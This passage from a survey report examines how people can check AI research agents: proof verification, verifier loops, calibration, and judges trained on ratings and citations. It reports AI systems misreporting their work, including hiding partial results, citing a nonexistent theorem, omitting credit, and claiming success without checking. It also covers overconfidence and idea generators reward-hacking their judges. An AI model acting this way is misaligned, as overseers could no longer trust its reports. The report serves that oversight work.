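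Developers could require an agent to redesign the study or stop if the same major objection remains after two rounds of review. The agent should not be able to waive this rule. Kirgis and colleagues tried to keep two agents from committing too early by blocking them from writing for 48 hours, but let a subagent lift the block if it judged the exploration sufficient. Both agents still committed too early.

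### What a human checker should ask for

In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) tested two AI research systems for four flaws that are easy to overlook: unsuitable benchmarks, leaks of test data, misuse of metrics and choosing results after seeing them. They found several of these flaws and recommend that journals and conferences require the underlying records along with any AI-written paper. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) examines which records are public for existing systems and offers a reporting checklist.

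The failures described above suggest asking for these records:

| Record | What it can reveal |
|---|---|
| The research plan, saved before the first experiment | Missing comparisons, or a measure of success chosen afterwards |
| A log of every run, including failed and abandoned ones | How many attempts lie behind the reported success |
| The code, settings and raw output for each result | Invented numbers, or a method that differs from its description |
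| The training and test data, with the code that separated them | Overlap between the two |
| A source for each factual claim | Unsupported statements and false references |
| Every AI review, with the changes that followed | Favorable reviews quoted selectively, or flaws answered only with caveats |
| A list of human interventions and choices | How much of the selection people did |

The checker should ask for the draft that still contains the source tags, because a system may remove them before publication, as ScientistOne does. If time is short, the checker should first rerun the main result and compare the paper's tables with the raw output. The checker should then look into any objection that keeps coming up in the AI reviews, since the agent may have reworded the paper without fixing the study.

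## Having an AI system check its own proofs

A mathematical proof contains its whole argument, and software can sometimes check every step, whereas a reviewer needs the code and data to check an experiment. Mathematics should therefore be one of the easiest fields in which an AI system can judge its own results. But checking the steps only shows whether a proof is correct, not whether it proves the intended statement or whether the result is new or important.

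A proof can be correct and answer the intended question without being new or difficult. Thomas Bloom's website collects the many unsolved problems left by the 20th-century mathematician Paul Erdős. *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) describes how Aletheia, a Google DeepMind research agent, found a counterexample to problem 397. The counterexample was correct and answered what Erdős had asked. But the problem turned out to be a variant of one from a 2012 Chinese selection test for the International Mathematical Olympiad, so the answer was not new and was simple enough for a school contest.

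### What a proof checker settles

Lean is a formal language with a built-in proof checker. The user writes the definitions, the statement and the proof in Lean, and a small program called the kernel checks whether each step follows by fixed rules of logic. The kernel rejects a proof with a gap, however persuasive any accompanying explanation is. An AI system can therefore submit thousands of attempts with little risk that the kernel accepts an invalid one.

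In *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search*, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2026) used Lean in this way on open problems. Their best agent resolved 9 of 353 Erdős problems for a few hundred dollars per problem. A basic agent that only alternated between writing a proof and running Lean on it resolved the same 9, though it cost more on the hardest problems.

Someone still has to check what Lean's kernel accepted. Users can fill a gap in a proof with the placeholder "sorry" or add an unproved assumption as an axiom, but software can find both. It is harder to confirm that the formal statement matches the original problem. For example, Lean's natural numbers can't be negative, so subtracting 5 from 3 gives 0. A model that overlooks this when it translates a problem can give a valid proof of the wrong statement.

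How hard it is to check a theorem's statement depends on the definitions it uses, not on the length of the proof. In November 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge and Anthropic's Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Liu (2026), in *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*, reports that the Lean proof has about 17 million lines. Nobody could read all of that, but the hypothesis takes only a few lines to state.

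Mathematicians have formalized only a tiny part of the research literature, so a model that works in Lean has fewer known results to build on. Lean's kernel also does not test whether a theorem is new or useful.

### Checking proofs in ordinary language

Aletheia and many similar agents write proofs in ordinary mathematical English, which no kernel can check. They work in a loop:

1. A model writes a proof.
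2. A judge model, called the verifier, reads the proof and looks for errors.
3. If it finds any, the first model revises the proof or starts again.
4. The loop ends when the verifier approves a proof or the budget runs out.

The loop corrects many mistakes, but it also selects for mistakes that the verifier misses. Suppose a verifier approves 10% of wrong proofs, and the system makes 20 attempts at a problem it can't solve. If the verdicts are independent, the chance that the verifier approves at least one wrong proof is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. Requiring two independent approvals would cut this to 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%. In practice, a second verdict helps less, because two copies of a model tend to miss the same errors.

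*Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026) supports part of this reasoning. When a panel of judges had to agree unanimously, a larger share of its approvals were right than under majority voting, but it missed more correct proofs. The best cheap judges agreed with the reference pass-or-fail grades as well as leading models did, at 1–10% of the cost, so a developer can afford several verdicts on each proof.

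AI judges can also fail by assuming that the statement is true. *QEDBENCH* (2026), a test of AI grading on university-level proofs, included some false statements. In one problem, half of an "if and only if" claim was wrong. Strong models gave a counterexample, but AI judges took points off because the task was to prove the claim. For a false statement in algebra, AI judges rewarded supposed proofs that human graders scored 0. A system that invents its own conjectures will often try to prove false ones, so its verifier needs to consider that the statement may be false.

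It is hard to measure how often this happens in research mathematics, because few people can grade the proofs. *LemmaBench* (2026) takes lemmas, the intermediate results in a proof, from research papers and has models prove them. Its AI judges sometimes disagreed about which proofs were correct, and experts reviewed only 44.

Even repeated review by strong models can miss an error. Liu reports that Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra found nothing wrong with a number theory paper in 12 rounds of review. OSVerify, an agent that Liu helped develop, then found an error using an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. In OSVerify, one model proposes possible errors and another tests whether each is real. OSVerify also found mistakes that OpenAI's internal model had overlooked in all 11 of the OpenAI preprints that Liu lists. These are selected successes, so they don't show how often reviews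 fail or how serious the mistakes were.

Expert verdicts aren't perfectly reliable either. Five mathematicians graded Aletheia's first solution to Erdős problem 1051, and four accepted it. The fifth objected to a step that the model had justified with "standard comparison theorems", and the graders still disagreed after discussing it.

### Three rounds of First Proof

First Proof, a project run by research mathematicians, tests AI systems on problems that its contributors have solved but not published. Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues released the first round of ten questions in February 2026 and kept the answers encrypted (*First Proof*, 2026). Liu reports that experts judged about 5 of the solutions by OpenAI's internal model correct, and that most assessors accepted 6 of Aletheia's. The organizers found some submitted solutions nearly impossible to check, according to the Harvard Mathematics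 Department's *First Proof's second batch of math problems test AI*.

They ran the second round themselves. Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *First Proof Second Batch*, gave ten new problems to four systems and had at least two experts referee each solution without knowing which system had written it. A solution passed if it was essentially flawless or needed only minor revisions. These are the editors' decisions:

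| System | Passed | Needed major revisions | Rejected | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | 6 | 1 | 2 | $3,186 |
| UCLA Moonshot Harness | 5 | 1 | 4 | $4,799 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | 5 | 1 | 4 | $117 |
| Princeton Momus | 1 | 0 | 9 | $1,014 |

ProofCouncil has only nine solutions because of a technical fault. Both ProofCouncil and the UCLA system relied mainly on the model underlying ChatGPT 5.5 Pro. ProofCouncil solved two problems that ChatGPT 5.5 Pro failed, but the UCLA system solved the same five problems as ChatGPT 5.5 Pro at about 41 times the cost.

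According to the editors' summaries, the systems clearly admitted that their work was partial in only five of the 22 solutions that did not pass. Three of the five were by Momus, but a software fault had inserted disclaimers into some of its output, so those admissions may not reflect the model's judgment. The editors report no such admission in any of ChatGPT 5.5 Pro's five failures. OpenAI supplied a prompt instructing it not to return until it had a complete proof, which may have discouraged it from admitting gaps.

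Referees often found that solutions explained routine steps in great detail and passed quickly over the hardest one. On one geometry problem, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro cited a theorem that was essentially the result it had to prove. It attributed the theorem to an earlier paper by Larry Guth, the problem's author, but the paper contains no such theorem. On another problem, it misquoted a published result that holds "almost everywhere" as holding everywhere, which removed the main difficulty. The editors note that a non-expert would struggle to spot this error.

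A correct solution could also fail to credit its source. Three systems solved a problem from Richard Schwartz by adapting his published proof of a similar result. ProofCouncil followed parts of that proof line by line and kept its labels, but never cited the paper. Both referees still passed the solution because First Proof gave most weight to correctness.

For the third round, in October 2026, First Proof (2026) introduced negative scores for wrong answers, so that a system would score higher by submitting nothing than by submitting a wrong proof. If a correct proof earned one point and a wrong one lost a point, a system should submit a proof only when it was more than 50% likely to be right.

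*Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) gives the results for the ten problems. ProofCouncil solved nine, GPT-6 Astra seven, MerLean four and Humanize none. Siege, a system from Anthropic based on Claude Opus 5.5, solved three. It declined five problems, which avoided some penalties, but two of the five proofs it submitted failed. Nobody graded what it might have submitted for the problems it declined, so the result can't show whether it was right to hold back. Humanize's submissions all contained major errors, although it could have left problems blank without penalty.

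### From 700 Erdős problems to four new answers

Feng and colleagues followed Aletheia's answers through all four questions. In December 2025, they ran it on the 700 problems that Bloom's website then listed as open. The results narrowed as follows:

| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Problems attempted | 700 |
| Solutions that Aletheia's own verifier passed | 212 |
| Solutions that people could clearly grade | 200 |
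| Correct solutions | 63 |
| Correct solutions to the intended problem | 13 |
| Solutions already in the literature | 9 |
| Apparently new solutions | 4 |

Of the 200 clearly graded solutions that the verifier had passed, 137 (68.5%) were fundamentally flawed. The false-positive rate also depends on how many wrong solutions the verifier rejected. It passed no solution for 488 problems. Even if it had correctly rejected a wrong solution to each of those, it would have passed 137 of 625 wrong solutions, so its false-positive rate was at least about 22% per problem. That figure includes the effect of any retries in the loop.

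The verifier was still useful, because the team could not have graded all 700 answers. But people did most of the judging. Non-specialists first reduced the candidates to 27, which specialists then examined closely.

Another 50 solutions were correct but answered a question that Erdős had not meant to ask. Sometimes the website or Erdős had left out a condition, which made the problem trivial. More often, a technical term had two valid meanings and Aletheia used the wrong one, because nobody had given it the website's conventions. Lean would not have caught these mistakes if the formal statement had contained the same misreading. Aletheia solved problem 75, a difficult question, exactly as Erdős had published it, but experts then concluded that his wording was flawed.

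Checking novelty took longer than checking the mathematics. Nine of the problems already had solutions in the literature. For five of them, Aletheia found the published solution itself. For the other four, it produced a solution and people later found an earlier one. Feng and colleagues saw no sign in its logs that it had copied the earlier solutions, but it may have absorbed them in training, which they call "subconscious plagiarism". The answer to problem 1089 appeared in an offhand remark in a 1981 paper whose authors seemed unaware that they had solved an Erdős problem.

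The team once counted nine apparently new solutions. The count fell as they searched further, and again after they consulted outside experts and published the results. None of these reductions came from an error in the mathematics. *From Solvers to Research* (2026), a survey of the field, still lists five new solutions, while the latest version of the study lists four.

Feng and colleagues think that none of the remaining four would justify a research paper by itself, and that some are at the level of student exercises. They consider only problem 1051 of somewhat wider interest. Aletheia's success therefore shows that some listed problems were obscure, but does not show that it could solve hard ones. Later systems have solved much harder problems, but the checks for meaning and novelty are still necessary.

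People can make the same mistake about novelty. In October 2025, OpenAI staff announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open Erdős problems. *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025) later made clear that GPT-5 had found solutions that other mathematicians had already published. On Bloom's website, "open" means roughly that at least one professional mathematician has searched the internet for a solution and found none. Finding the papers was still useful because it stops people from working on solved problems.

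### The proofs of autumn 2026

AI systems now solve major open problems. In September 2026, OpenAI proved that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can break down in finite time when an outside force acts on the fluid. The Lean proof is about 230,000 lines long, according to Liu. People can still dispute whether such a proof establishes the intended statement. Scientific American explained that OpenAI's proof solved the prize problem as the Clay Mathematics Institute had written it, but many experts had imagined a version without the outside force. In November, Tristan Buckmaster and Alpöge posted a proof of that version, written with a lot of help from AI. According to Liu, it came with about 600,000 lines of Lean, but nobody outside the project had checked it and its numerical part was unreleased.

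There was also a dispute over credit. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reported that the September announcement raised questions about unpublished research by outside mathematicians. Buckmaster and Alpöge had been working on a similar approach with help from Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. According to Buckmaster, OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck said that the model had not had access to Buckmaster's prompts, but would not say whether its training had included user data. Checking the proof can't settle the dispute, which is about where the idea came from.

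In October, OpenAI released results on 372 problems. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, found that 42% came with a complete Lean proof. When they wrote, four days after the release, nobody had confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for mathematics at this level.

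OpenAI's proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory exists is the clearest case where correctness is secure but credit is disputed. Physicists use this theory to describe the strong nuclear force, but nobody had proved that it was mathematically well defined in four dimensions. OpenAI gave the proof to a committee of five experts. In early November, Douglas and colleagues were checking that the Lean definitions and statements matched the standard ones in physics and mathematics.

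Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) wrote in their 25 November statement, *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, that a computer settles whether the formal proof is valid, and that the hard question was "whether the theorem proved is the one announced". OpenAI's first formal theorem was slightly too weak to establish that the constructed theory was Yang–Mills theory. The committee wrote stronger tests, and the submission passed them.

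The committee also found that OpenAI's submission did not properly credit the earlier work that the construction builds on. This doesn't weaken the theorem, and Lean would accept the same proof whatever references came with it. But a reader needs to know what the earlier work contained to judge how much the AI system added. The proof that the theory exists can be new even if important parts of the construction are not, so a single verdict of "new" or "not new" would be misleading.

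### Proving theorems and judging them

A system that proves the Riemann hypothesis in Lean might not have been able to recognize the proof as correct without Lean. A reliable checker rejects incorrect proofs, so even a system with poor judgment can succeed if it makes enough attempts.

Such long proofs are still evidence of some skill at judging unfinished work. A system has to decide which intermediate results are probably true and which approach deserves more computing time, and random choices would rarely lead to a proof. But the successes don't show how much of that skill extra computing could replace.

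The failures would be more informative. OpenAI's model attempted about 4,000 problems to get its 372 results. Its self-evaluation was good if it correctly reported that it had failed on most of the rest, but poor if it wrote thousands of confident but wrong proofs that Lean or a person then rejected. Outsiders can't tell which is closer to the truth, because OpenAI published the prompts and summaries of the model's attempts for only ten of the results.

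The famous proofs are also weak evidence that AI systems can choose important questions, since mathematicians had long recognized that these problems were important. The October release included 90 of the "top 500" open problems, but AI models had ranked that list. In Adamczewski and Bloom's *FrontierMath Erdős*, Bloom chose 68 of 652 open Erdős problems for their interest and difficulty, and GPT-6 Astra solved 3% of them with a budget of $300 per problem. This tests the model's problem solving but not its judgment of importance, because Bloom selected the problems. Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues wrote in June that they had no concrete proposal for measuring whether AI systems can produce interesting new conjectures.

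A model's judgment of whether its own proofs are correct would be easier to test. Before each run of Lean, a developer could have the model estimate how likely its proof is to pass, then compare those estimates with the results. The test should include ordinary-language drafts as well as finished Lean code, since a system often has to decide from a draft whether an argument is worth formalizing.

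## Correcting for overconfidence and training better judges

If a model gives each of its proofs a 90% chance of passing Lean and only half pass, a developer can measure the error and adjust for it. Verdicts on research ideas are harder to correct because they can be wrong in several ways. A judge overrates ideas if its scores are too high, for example if the ideas it scores 8 out of 10 deserve a 6 on average. It is overconfident if its stated certainty is too high, for example if only half of the verdicts it calls 90% certain are right. Selection error can arise even when the scores are right on average, because the highest score in a large batch usually goes to an idea that the judge happened to overrate.

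A judge can make one of these errors without the others. Bansal and colleagues cite studies that found language models keep their probabilities too close to 50% on yes-or-no questions but overestimate the size of effects in social science experiments.

### How often agents expect to succeed

*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) had three models attempt 100 difficult software tasks. A separate agent running the same model estimated the chance of success, once from the task alone and once after reading the finished code. It could read files but not run tests.

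| Model | Actual success rate | Average estimate after reading the code | Success ranked above failure, estimate before the work | Success ranked above failure, estimate after the work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 73% | 62% | 58% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 53% | 51% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 64% | 55% |

The last two columns show how often a successful attempt got a higher estimate than a failed one, where guessing gives 50%. Seeing the finished code seemed to make the estimates slightly less useful, although the differences could be due to chance. In one case, an agent gave a 45% chance of success beforehand because the task required an exact setting name that it couldn't look up. Another copy of the agent estimated 82% after reading the plausible-looking code, but the code failed.

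Self-preference doesn't explain these results. GPT-5.2-Codex favored its own code by 23 percentage points, but Gemini 3 Pro preferred GPT-5.2-Codex's code to its own. The agents were overconfident in every combination.

Confidence during the work was no better at warning of failure. Claude Opus 4.5's average estimate fell from 58% when a quarter of the work was done to 17% at three quarters, but it fell for successful attempts as well as failed ones. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, found the opposite trend in several models, which became more overconfident as they worked. A system that stopped a project when the agent's confidence dropped could therefore abandon good work or continue with bad work, depending on the model.

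Coding tasks have clearer goals than research, but research agents are also too optimistic. In *The Little Scientist* (2026), agents predicted a range for an algorithm's score before testing it. The actual score fell within the range only 32–61% of the time, depending on the setup. In four of the five setups, most of the scores outside the range fell below it, so the agents were overrating their work as well as setting their ranges too narrowly. Their predictions did not improve during a run, even though they could see their earlier predictions.

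In *ResearchGym* (2026), an agent reported that its "pipeline is in strong state" when its average score was about 17 and the baseline's was 3,395. It had just changed the code or started a job, and had not checked the results. Doing the background work does not necessarily improve an agent's forecasts. In *rTaste*, agents forecast whether their proposed experiments would pass thresholds the agents had set themselves. A fresh copy of the agent that had read only the original paper and the proposals forecast the results about as well.

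Barkan and colleagues found that models' decisions about which tasks to accept were roughly rational given their own estimates. The poor decisions came from the estimates, so correcting the estimates should improve the decisions. After seeing their own failures, some models became less overconfident and made better choices, but others did not.

### Adjusting the stated confidence

Kaddour and colleagues also told the estimating agent to look for bugs before giving its estimate. This reduced the average gap between stated confidence and actual success from 42 percentage points to 30 for GPT-5.2-Codex and from 37 to 24 for Claude Opus 4.5, but raised the cost from $0.23 to $0.52 per task.

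With the prompt, GPT-5.2-Codex lowered its estimates by about the same amount for good and bad code, so it became less overconfident but no better at telling the two apart. Claude Opus 4.5 lowered its estimates more for bad code, and it ranked a success above a failure in 64% of cases, up from 55%, though the increase could be due to chance.

If a judge's only problem is that its stated confidence is too high, a developer can correct it without a new prompt. Platt scaling uses past results to fit a curve that converts each stated confidence into a success rate. It reduced GPT-5.2-Codex's gap to 1 point. But an agent that answered 35% for every task would also have had almost no gap, and its answers would be useless for deciding which code to check. Recalibration brings a judge's confidence closer to its actual success rate but doesn't improve its ranking.

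Lowering every score equally to correct for overrating leaves the ideas in the same order. A stricter cutoff rejects good ideas along with bad ones, as happened with the strict prompt in SoundnessBench.

### Why the top-scored idea disappoints

Suppose a judge scores 100 ideas, its scores have a correlation of 0.35 with the ideas' true quality, and both follow bell curves. Measure scores and quality in standard deviations above their averages. The highest of 100 scores will be about 2.5 on average, which looks exceptional. But an idea's expected quality is only the correlation times its score:

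expected quality = 0.35 × 2.5 ≈ 0.9.

On a scale with an average of 5 and a standard deviation of 1, the winner appears to be a 7.5 but is more likely to be around 5.9, with the rest of its lead due to luck.

The judge is still much better than random choice, which would yield an average idea. Its top choice would be better than average about 82% of the time. With a correlation of 0.7, the expected quality doubles to about 1.8 and the chance that its top choice is better than average rises to 99%.

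| Number of ideas | Top score | Expected quality, correlation 0.35 | Expected quality, correlation 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 2.5 | 0.9 | 1.8 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 1.1 | 2.3 |

Generating more ideas is a poor substitute for a better judge. The judge with a correlation of 0.7 does about as well with 10 ideas as the weaker judge does with 1,000. Testing several ideas also helps. If experiments reveal true quality, testing the weaker judge's top five ideas and keeping the best would give an expected quality of about 1.8, the same as the stronger judge's top pick.

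To avoid overestimating the idea it picks, a system can multiply each score's distance from the average by the correlation between scores and actual outcomes. This doesn't change which idea comes first, but it matters when the system is deciding whether to start a new idea or continue a project that already has results.

The 0.35 in this example is the highest correlation any judge reached in the Chicago survey by Bao and colleagues. Because one scientist's rating is a noisy measure of quality, a judge's correlation with true quality could be higher. The calculation also assumes the judge's errors are random. If the judge consistently overrates a certain kind of idea, too many of those ideas will rank near the top, and the winner may be worse than the formula predicts.

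### Getting more out of an existing judge

In the Chicago survey, asking the judges for extreme scores barely widened the spread of their ratings. Even a wider spread would not have changed the ranking or the correlation with quality if the scores had been stretched evenly.

Think-Probe-Respond, the method that Schopf and colleagues developed for RINoBench's five-step novelty scale, bypasses the model's stated score:

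1. The model reads an idea and related work and reasons about its novelty. It sees descriptions of the five levels but no numbers.
2. When the reasoning ends, a program reads the activity in the model's last layer. A small classifier, trained on ideas that experts had scored, uses that activity to predict the level.
3. The program inserts the description of that level into the model's output, and the model writes a justification to match.

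It raised macro-F1 by an average of 22.3% across nine openly available models, compared with the best alternative for each model. The alternatives included example judgments, step-by-step reasoning, prompts from other research systems and fine-tuning. Most models now recognized some ideas at both ends of the scale, though the Qwen models never correctly identified a "not novel" one.

But the scores remained low, between 20.0 and 25.2 out of 100. Random answers would get about 18.5, so the alternatives had scored close to chance. The method also requires access to a model's internal activity, which companies don't usually provide for their leading models. The model writes its justification after the verdict, so a wrong verdict may come with a persuasive defense.

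The measurements only partly support Schopf and colleagues' view that models contain more information about an idea's novelty than their answers express. A classifier using the model's activity at the first word of its reasoning already averaged 20.0, compared with 22.3 at the end. Much of the small improvement over guessing may therefore come from training the classifier on expert scores rather than from the model's reasoning.

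More reasoning rarely helps with these judgments. Gong, Li and Zhou (2026), in *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences*, had GPT-5.5 sort 1,520 social science ideas into four quality levels, then compared its answers with the prestige of the journals that had published the ideas. It was right 31.2% of the time with high reasoning effort and 32.3% with reasoning turned off, where guessing gives 25%. Training a model to reason may not help either. Mule and colleagues trained models to forecast which of two methods would score higher. The model that answered directly was right 77.1% of the time, and the model that reasoned first was right 71.35% of the time, though it does give reasons that a person can check.

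Including example judgments in prompts had mixed results on RINoBench, where no prompting method was consistently best. Adjusting a prompt to fit a few examples can also make a judge seem more reliable than it is. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), developers tuned a judge until it agreed with people on 80% of 15 software repositories, but it agreed on only 51.9% of the full set of 54. If the 15 were part of that set, agreement on the other 39 was about 41%.

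Examples may be more useful for learning what a particular researcher likes. *Learning Individual Scientific Taste with Privileged Hindsight Distillation* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) adapted a general judge to individual researchers in quantum computing. With 15 comparisons from each person, the adapted judge could reproduce opposite preferences about the same pair of projects. This suggests that one judge can't satisfy everyone, though the evidence is early and comes from only seven researchers.

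Using several judges helps only if they make different mistakes. In 87% of tasks, Kaddour and colleagues' three models agreed before the work began on whether an attempt would succeed, but only 13% of those shared predictions were right, because the models nearly always predicted success. After they looked for bugs in the finished code, they agreed on 44% of tasks and were right on 38% of those. In Gong and colleagues' study, averaging two trained judges improved accuracy in three of eight fields, by at most 3.5 percentage points, and made no difference or lowered accuracy in the others.

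### A judge trained on scientists' ratings

Another option is to train a judge on human ratings instead of describing good research in a prompt. Bao and colleagues used the ratings from their survey to train Qwen3-14B, an openly available model, as a reward model. It gives each hypothesis separate scores for novelty, feasibility and probability of being true.

The training uses the Bradley–Terry formula, which turns two scores into the probability that a person prefers one option to the other. If hypotheses A and B have scores r_A and r_B, then

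P(A preferred to B) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B))).

If two hypotheses have equal scores, each has a predicted 50% chance of being the one the scientist rated higher. A lead of 1 raises the leading hypothesis's chance to 73%, and a lead of 3 raises it to 95%. Training adjusts the model to give the higher score to the hypothesis the scientist rated higher.

The basic formula treats a narrow preference the same as a strong one, so Bao and colleagues added a margin. For each pair, training tries to reduce

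loss = −ln[1 ÷ (1 + e^(−(d − λm)))],

where d is the preferred hypothesis's lead in the model's scores, m is the gap between the scientist's two ratings, and λ sets how much that gap counts. Suppose λ is 1 and the model gives the preferred hypothesis a lead of 2. If the scientist rated the hypotheses 6 and 5, the loss is only 0.31. If the ratings were 8 and 5, the loss is 1.31, so training pushes the scores further apart.

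Each scientist had rated five hypotheses, but Bao and colleagues trained the model on only the four pairs that were neighbors in each scientist's ranking. When they added pairs whose order followed from the others, the model reached about 90% accuracy on the training data but less than 60% on new data.

In 69% of new pairs, a version trained only on biology chose the hypothesis the scientist considered more novel. It was right on 62% of pairs for feasibility and 67% for probability. Three leading general-purpose reward models scored 47–51% on novelty, close to guessing, but they were weak baselines because they had learned from people's preferences among chatbot answers. A single version of the Chicago model for all fields scored 62–63% on novelty, only slightly above the 61% that o4-mini Deep Research reached by comparing hypotheses directly. That prompted judge was less dependable, however,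 because its answers changed with the order and wording.

Bao and colleagues also compare their model with conference reviewers, who agreed on 61% of pairs of papers. The comparison is imperfect for several reasons:

- The reviewers gave overall scores to finished papers, mostly in computer science, while the 69% is for the novelty of short hypotheses in biology.
- One scientist rated both hypotheses in each pair, so that person's harshness cancels out. The two papers in a conference pair usually had different reviewers.
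- The model's prompt included the scientist's own hypotheses, which gave it a clue to that person's opinions. The reviewers knew nothing about one another's work.

A fairer test would have a second biologist rate the same hypotheses and measure how often the two biologists agreed.

### A judge trained on journal decisions

Few fields have thousands of fresh ratings, but every field has journal publication records, which Gong and colleagues used in eight social sciences. They reduced each article to its research question and theoretical framing, and labeled it with one of four levels based on the journal's prestige. They then trained small models on 2,000 to 5,600 examples per field and tested them on articles published after June 2025.

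The best model's accuracy ranged from 55.0% in public administration to 85.5% in psychology, where guessing gives 25%. For management, Gong and colleagues also recruited 48 journal editors and editorial board members:

| Judge of management ideas | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Best trained model (Qwen3-4B) | 59.2% |
| Majority vote of the experts | 41.6% |
| Individual experts, average | 36.2% |
| 11 leading models, average | 31.1% |

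The trained models' confidence was also a better guide to whether they were right. Across the eight fields, when ideas were ranked by the models' confidence, the models were right on 94.6% of the top tenth. The gap between confidence and accuracy averaged 9 percentage points for one of the trained models and 63 for GPT-5.5. A system could therefore act on the confident verdicts and send the rest to a person. But the test had roughly equal numbers of ideas at each level, all from published articles, so accuracy could be lower on a batch of mostly weak AI-written ideas.

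Training probably taught the models where the boundaries between levels lay more than it taught them which ideas were better, so the result doesn't show that a small model is better than a journal editor at recognizing good ideas. The trained models had seen thousands of examples of how Gong and colleagues sorted the journals, while the experts and leading models had to guess the boundaries. The experts agreed moderately on the order of the ideas but hardly at all on their exact level. The leading models did much better when they only had to compare two ideas, reaching 74–79% accuracy, while a trained model reached 84.3%.

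The trained models may also have learned which topics each journal publishes. Gong and colleagues doubt that such shortcuts explain the results because untrained models did little better than guessing, but untrained models had no opportunity to learn the shortcuts. When the ideas were shortened to brief statements, the larger trained model's accuracy fell only from 55.0% to 49.2%, but a smaller one's fell from 57.5% to 33.3%. The smaller model apparently depended heavily on details of the text.

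### Whether trained judges learn fashion

A judge trained on journal decisions or citations could learn to reward what was popular at the time instead of quality. Gong and colleagues tested this by training a model on management articles from 2015–2020. Its accuracy on the 2025 articles was 46.7%, compared with 58.3% for the same model trained on recent ones. The version trained on older articles also put about 50% too many ideas in the top level, perhaps because standards had risen. Some of what it learned still applied at least five years later, but a developer would need to retrain such a judge regularly.

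Tong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, trained judges on 720,341 pairs of papers to predict which paper in each pair had more citations. The papers in a pair came from the same field and period. A prediction counted only if it stayed the same when the order changed. The table shows how training changed the accuracy of a Qwen model with 30 billion parameters:

| Test | Before training | After training |
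|---|---|---|
| Citations, papers through 2024 | 69.7% | 82.7% |
| Citations, papers from 2025 | 71.7% | 83.1% |
| Citations in physics, after training only on computer science | 64.4% | 70.9% |
| ICLR review scores | 76.8% | 88.5% |
| Online attention | 78.1% | 86.3% |

Training also raised accuracy by 8 to 12 points on pairs matched by topic and on pairs linked to the same researcher, so the judge was not just picking popular subjects or famous authors. But citations, review scores and online attention measure how people receive a paper, and a fashionable method can do well on all three. One year is also too short to show that a preference will last.

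The clearest way to keep a judge from learning what is fashionable is to train it on experimental results. Mule and colleagues trained a forecaster on benchmark results, and its accuracy held up when they reworded the ideas or checked for a bias toward longer or newer ones. It also showed some skill in fields outside language technology, though it was less accurate there. But a benchmark result shows only which method scored higher, not whether the question was worth asking. Fan and colleagues try to combine results with citations. During training, one model sees a project's later results and citations and uses them to improve the scoring guide of a judge that sees only the proposal.

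### Training an idea generator against a judge

A judge that works well as a filter may fail as a training target. A generator trained to raise a judge's scores tries many ideas, and training reinforces whatever the judge scores highly, including its mistakes. This can lead to reward hacking, where the score rises without any improvement in what it is meant to measure.

*Debate as Reward* (Salimi, Aghakasiri and colleagues, 2026) trained a model to propose solutions to research questions. A judge saw the question, the proposal and the abstract of a real paper, and gave a reward if the proposal matched the paper's idea. The model learned to write placeholders such as "... the answer part ..." instead of an idea. The judge filled in the missing idea while reasoning, compared its own version with the abstract and gave the reward.

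Salimi and colleagues tried more than 50 prompts for the judge, then replaced it with two analysts that debate each proposal and an evaluator that decides. On 177 examples labeled by seven experts, the share of rewards that were deserved rose from 85% with the single judge to 100%. But they used the same examples to choose among designs, so the 100% is probably too high. A fixed set of examples also can't include tricks that a generator hasn't learned yet.

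Cheating can be less obvious than a placeholder. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* describes an automatic prompt-rewriting program that found the judge favored certain technical terms. The program added a standard introduction full of those terms to every explanation, which raised the scores without adding substance.

Tong and colleagues used one of their citation-trained judges to train an idea generator. In majority votes by three leading models, its ideas beat those of the untrained generator 81.5% of the time. No person rated the ideas or carried them out, so it's unclear whether they had improved. When Tong and colleagues trained the generator with a judge that hadn't been trained on citations, it still won 73.0% of the time. Most of its success therefore didn't depend on the judge's citation training, and the generator may partly have learned to write what language models rate highly.

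Exploitation is an extreme form of selection error. In the calculation with 100 ideas, a higher-scoring idea always has higher expected quality, but the gain in quality is smaller than the gain in score. With enough optimization against the score, quality can fall while the score keeps rising. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) describes an experiment in which Gao and colleagues found a growing gap between score and quality, both when they trained a model against a judge and when they only picked the best of many outputs. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that the gap grows predictably with the amount of optimization. Repeated revision carries the same risk, even without training. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) reports that scores can keep rising while quality falls when one model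 repeatedly revises its work to get a higher score from another.

Gao and colleagues detected the gap by scoring the outputs with a second judge that was not used in training. A developer of a research system could do the same, but should also have experts rate samples from each stage of training, because two language models may share the weakness that the generator exploits. If the training judge's scores rise and the experts' ratings don't, the generator is learning to exploit the judge rather than to produce better research ideas.

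## Relying on AI judgment in automated alignment research

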